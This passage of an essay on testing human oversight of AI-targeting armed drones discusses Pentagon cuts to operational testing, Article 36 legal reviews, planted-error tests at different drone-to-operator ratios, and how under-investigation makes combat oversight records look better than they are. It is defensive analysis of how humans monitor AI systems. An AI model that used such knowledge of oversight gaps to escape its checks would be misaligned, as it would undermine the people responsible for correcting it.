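Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee tests of weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within about a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but by January it still had roughly 3.8 programmes per post, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

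Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". An operator's inability to catch a drone's mistakes is a shortfall of this kind, and it is easy to overlook when an exercise succeeds. Staff also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some operational tests.

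Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding, but said they might remove independent oversight. Independence is especially important for planted-error tests, because a programme office that runs one on its own system may have to report that its operators miss many errors, whereas an ordinary exercise will probably give it nothing bad to report.

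Demand for such testing is growing. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues note that the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement.

#### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. Boardman and McNeish include this review among the controls on a system before deployment. The article does not prescribe any tests, so reviewers could approve a weapon without knowing how many errors its operators catch. They could instead ask what share of errors operators catch at the planned number of drones per operator, and approve the weapon only up to that number. It is debatable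 whether a later move from four drones per operator to twelve would count as a new method of warfare and require another review, so it would be safer to state the limit in the original approval.

### Cost, delay and realism

Testing human overseers is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem for the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard about automation bias, but not that oversight works. Watching whether overseers catch errors provides better evidence, but it takes specialists and time, the results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with this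 kind of testing.

For armed drones, the amount of testing looks manageable. If each drone proposes 10 targets an hour, testing 4, 8, 12 and 16 drones per operator at the realistic error rate would take about 3,100 operator-hours. That is a little under two working years for one person, plus the time of the people who design the test and analyse the results. Much of the testing could take place in simulators. Repeating the full test every six weeks would be excessive, so a force could run a short test after routine updates and the full test only after changes to target recognition, alerts, displays or the number of drones per operator.

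Delay is a more serious objection for a country at war. Drake argues for fielding early versions quickly, learning from use and upgrading in short cycles, and Ukraine's experience supports this. An army that spends a year perfecting its tests may lose ground to one that does not. But a force can field drones while it tests, starting at a low ratio of drones to operators that operators have already shown they can handle, and raising it as results come in. Richard and colleagues recommend fielding in stages, with an expiry date for test evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. If the evidence expired without a new test, the unit would return to the last ratio that passed. The drawback is that the unit would need more operators or fly fewer drones in the meantime. A commander facing an emergency might reasonably exceed the tested ratio, but should record the decision.

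Critics can also object that no test reproduces combat, because simulated targets look wrong, nobody is shooting at the operator, and everyone knows that no one will die. In the airport tests, planted threats were easier to find than physical ones, but screeners' results on them still showed who was better. This suggests that a test of drone operators is more useful for comparing ratios than for predicting exactly how many errors they will catch in battle. Failure is also more informative than success, because an operator who misses a third of the errors in a quiet simulator is unlikely to do better under fire, while one who catches them all might still do worse.

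Combat reveals jamming, fear and enemy tricks that evaluators did not think of, but it is a poor way to count missed errors. If a drone destroys a farm lorry and everyone believes it was a military one, the strike will be recorded as a success. Suppose the drones make ten serious errors, the operators catch six, and investigators later discover only one of the four they missed. The operators will appear to have caught six errors out of seven, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. A force can therefore make its oversight look better by investigating less. Combat records are more useful as material for tests. A force could turn each mistake it discovers into a planted error, using the original footage, and find out how many other operators would have missed it.
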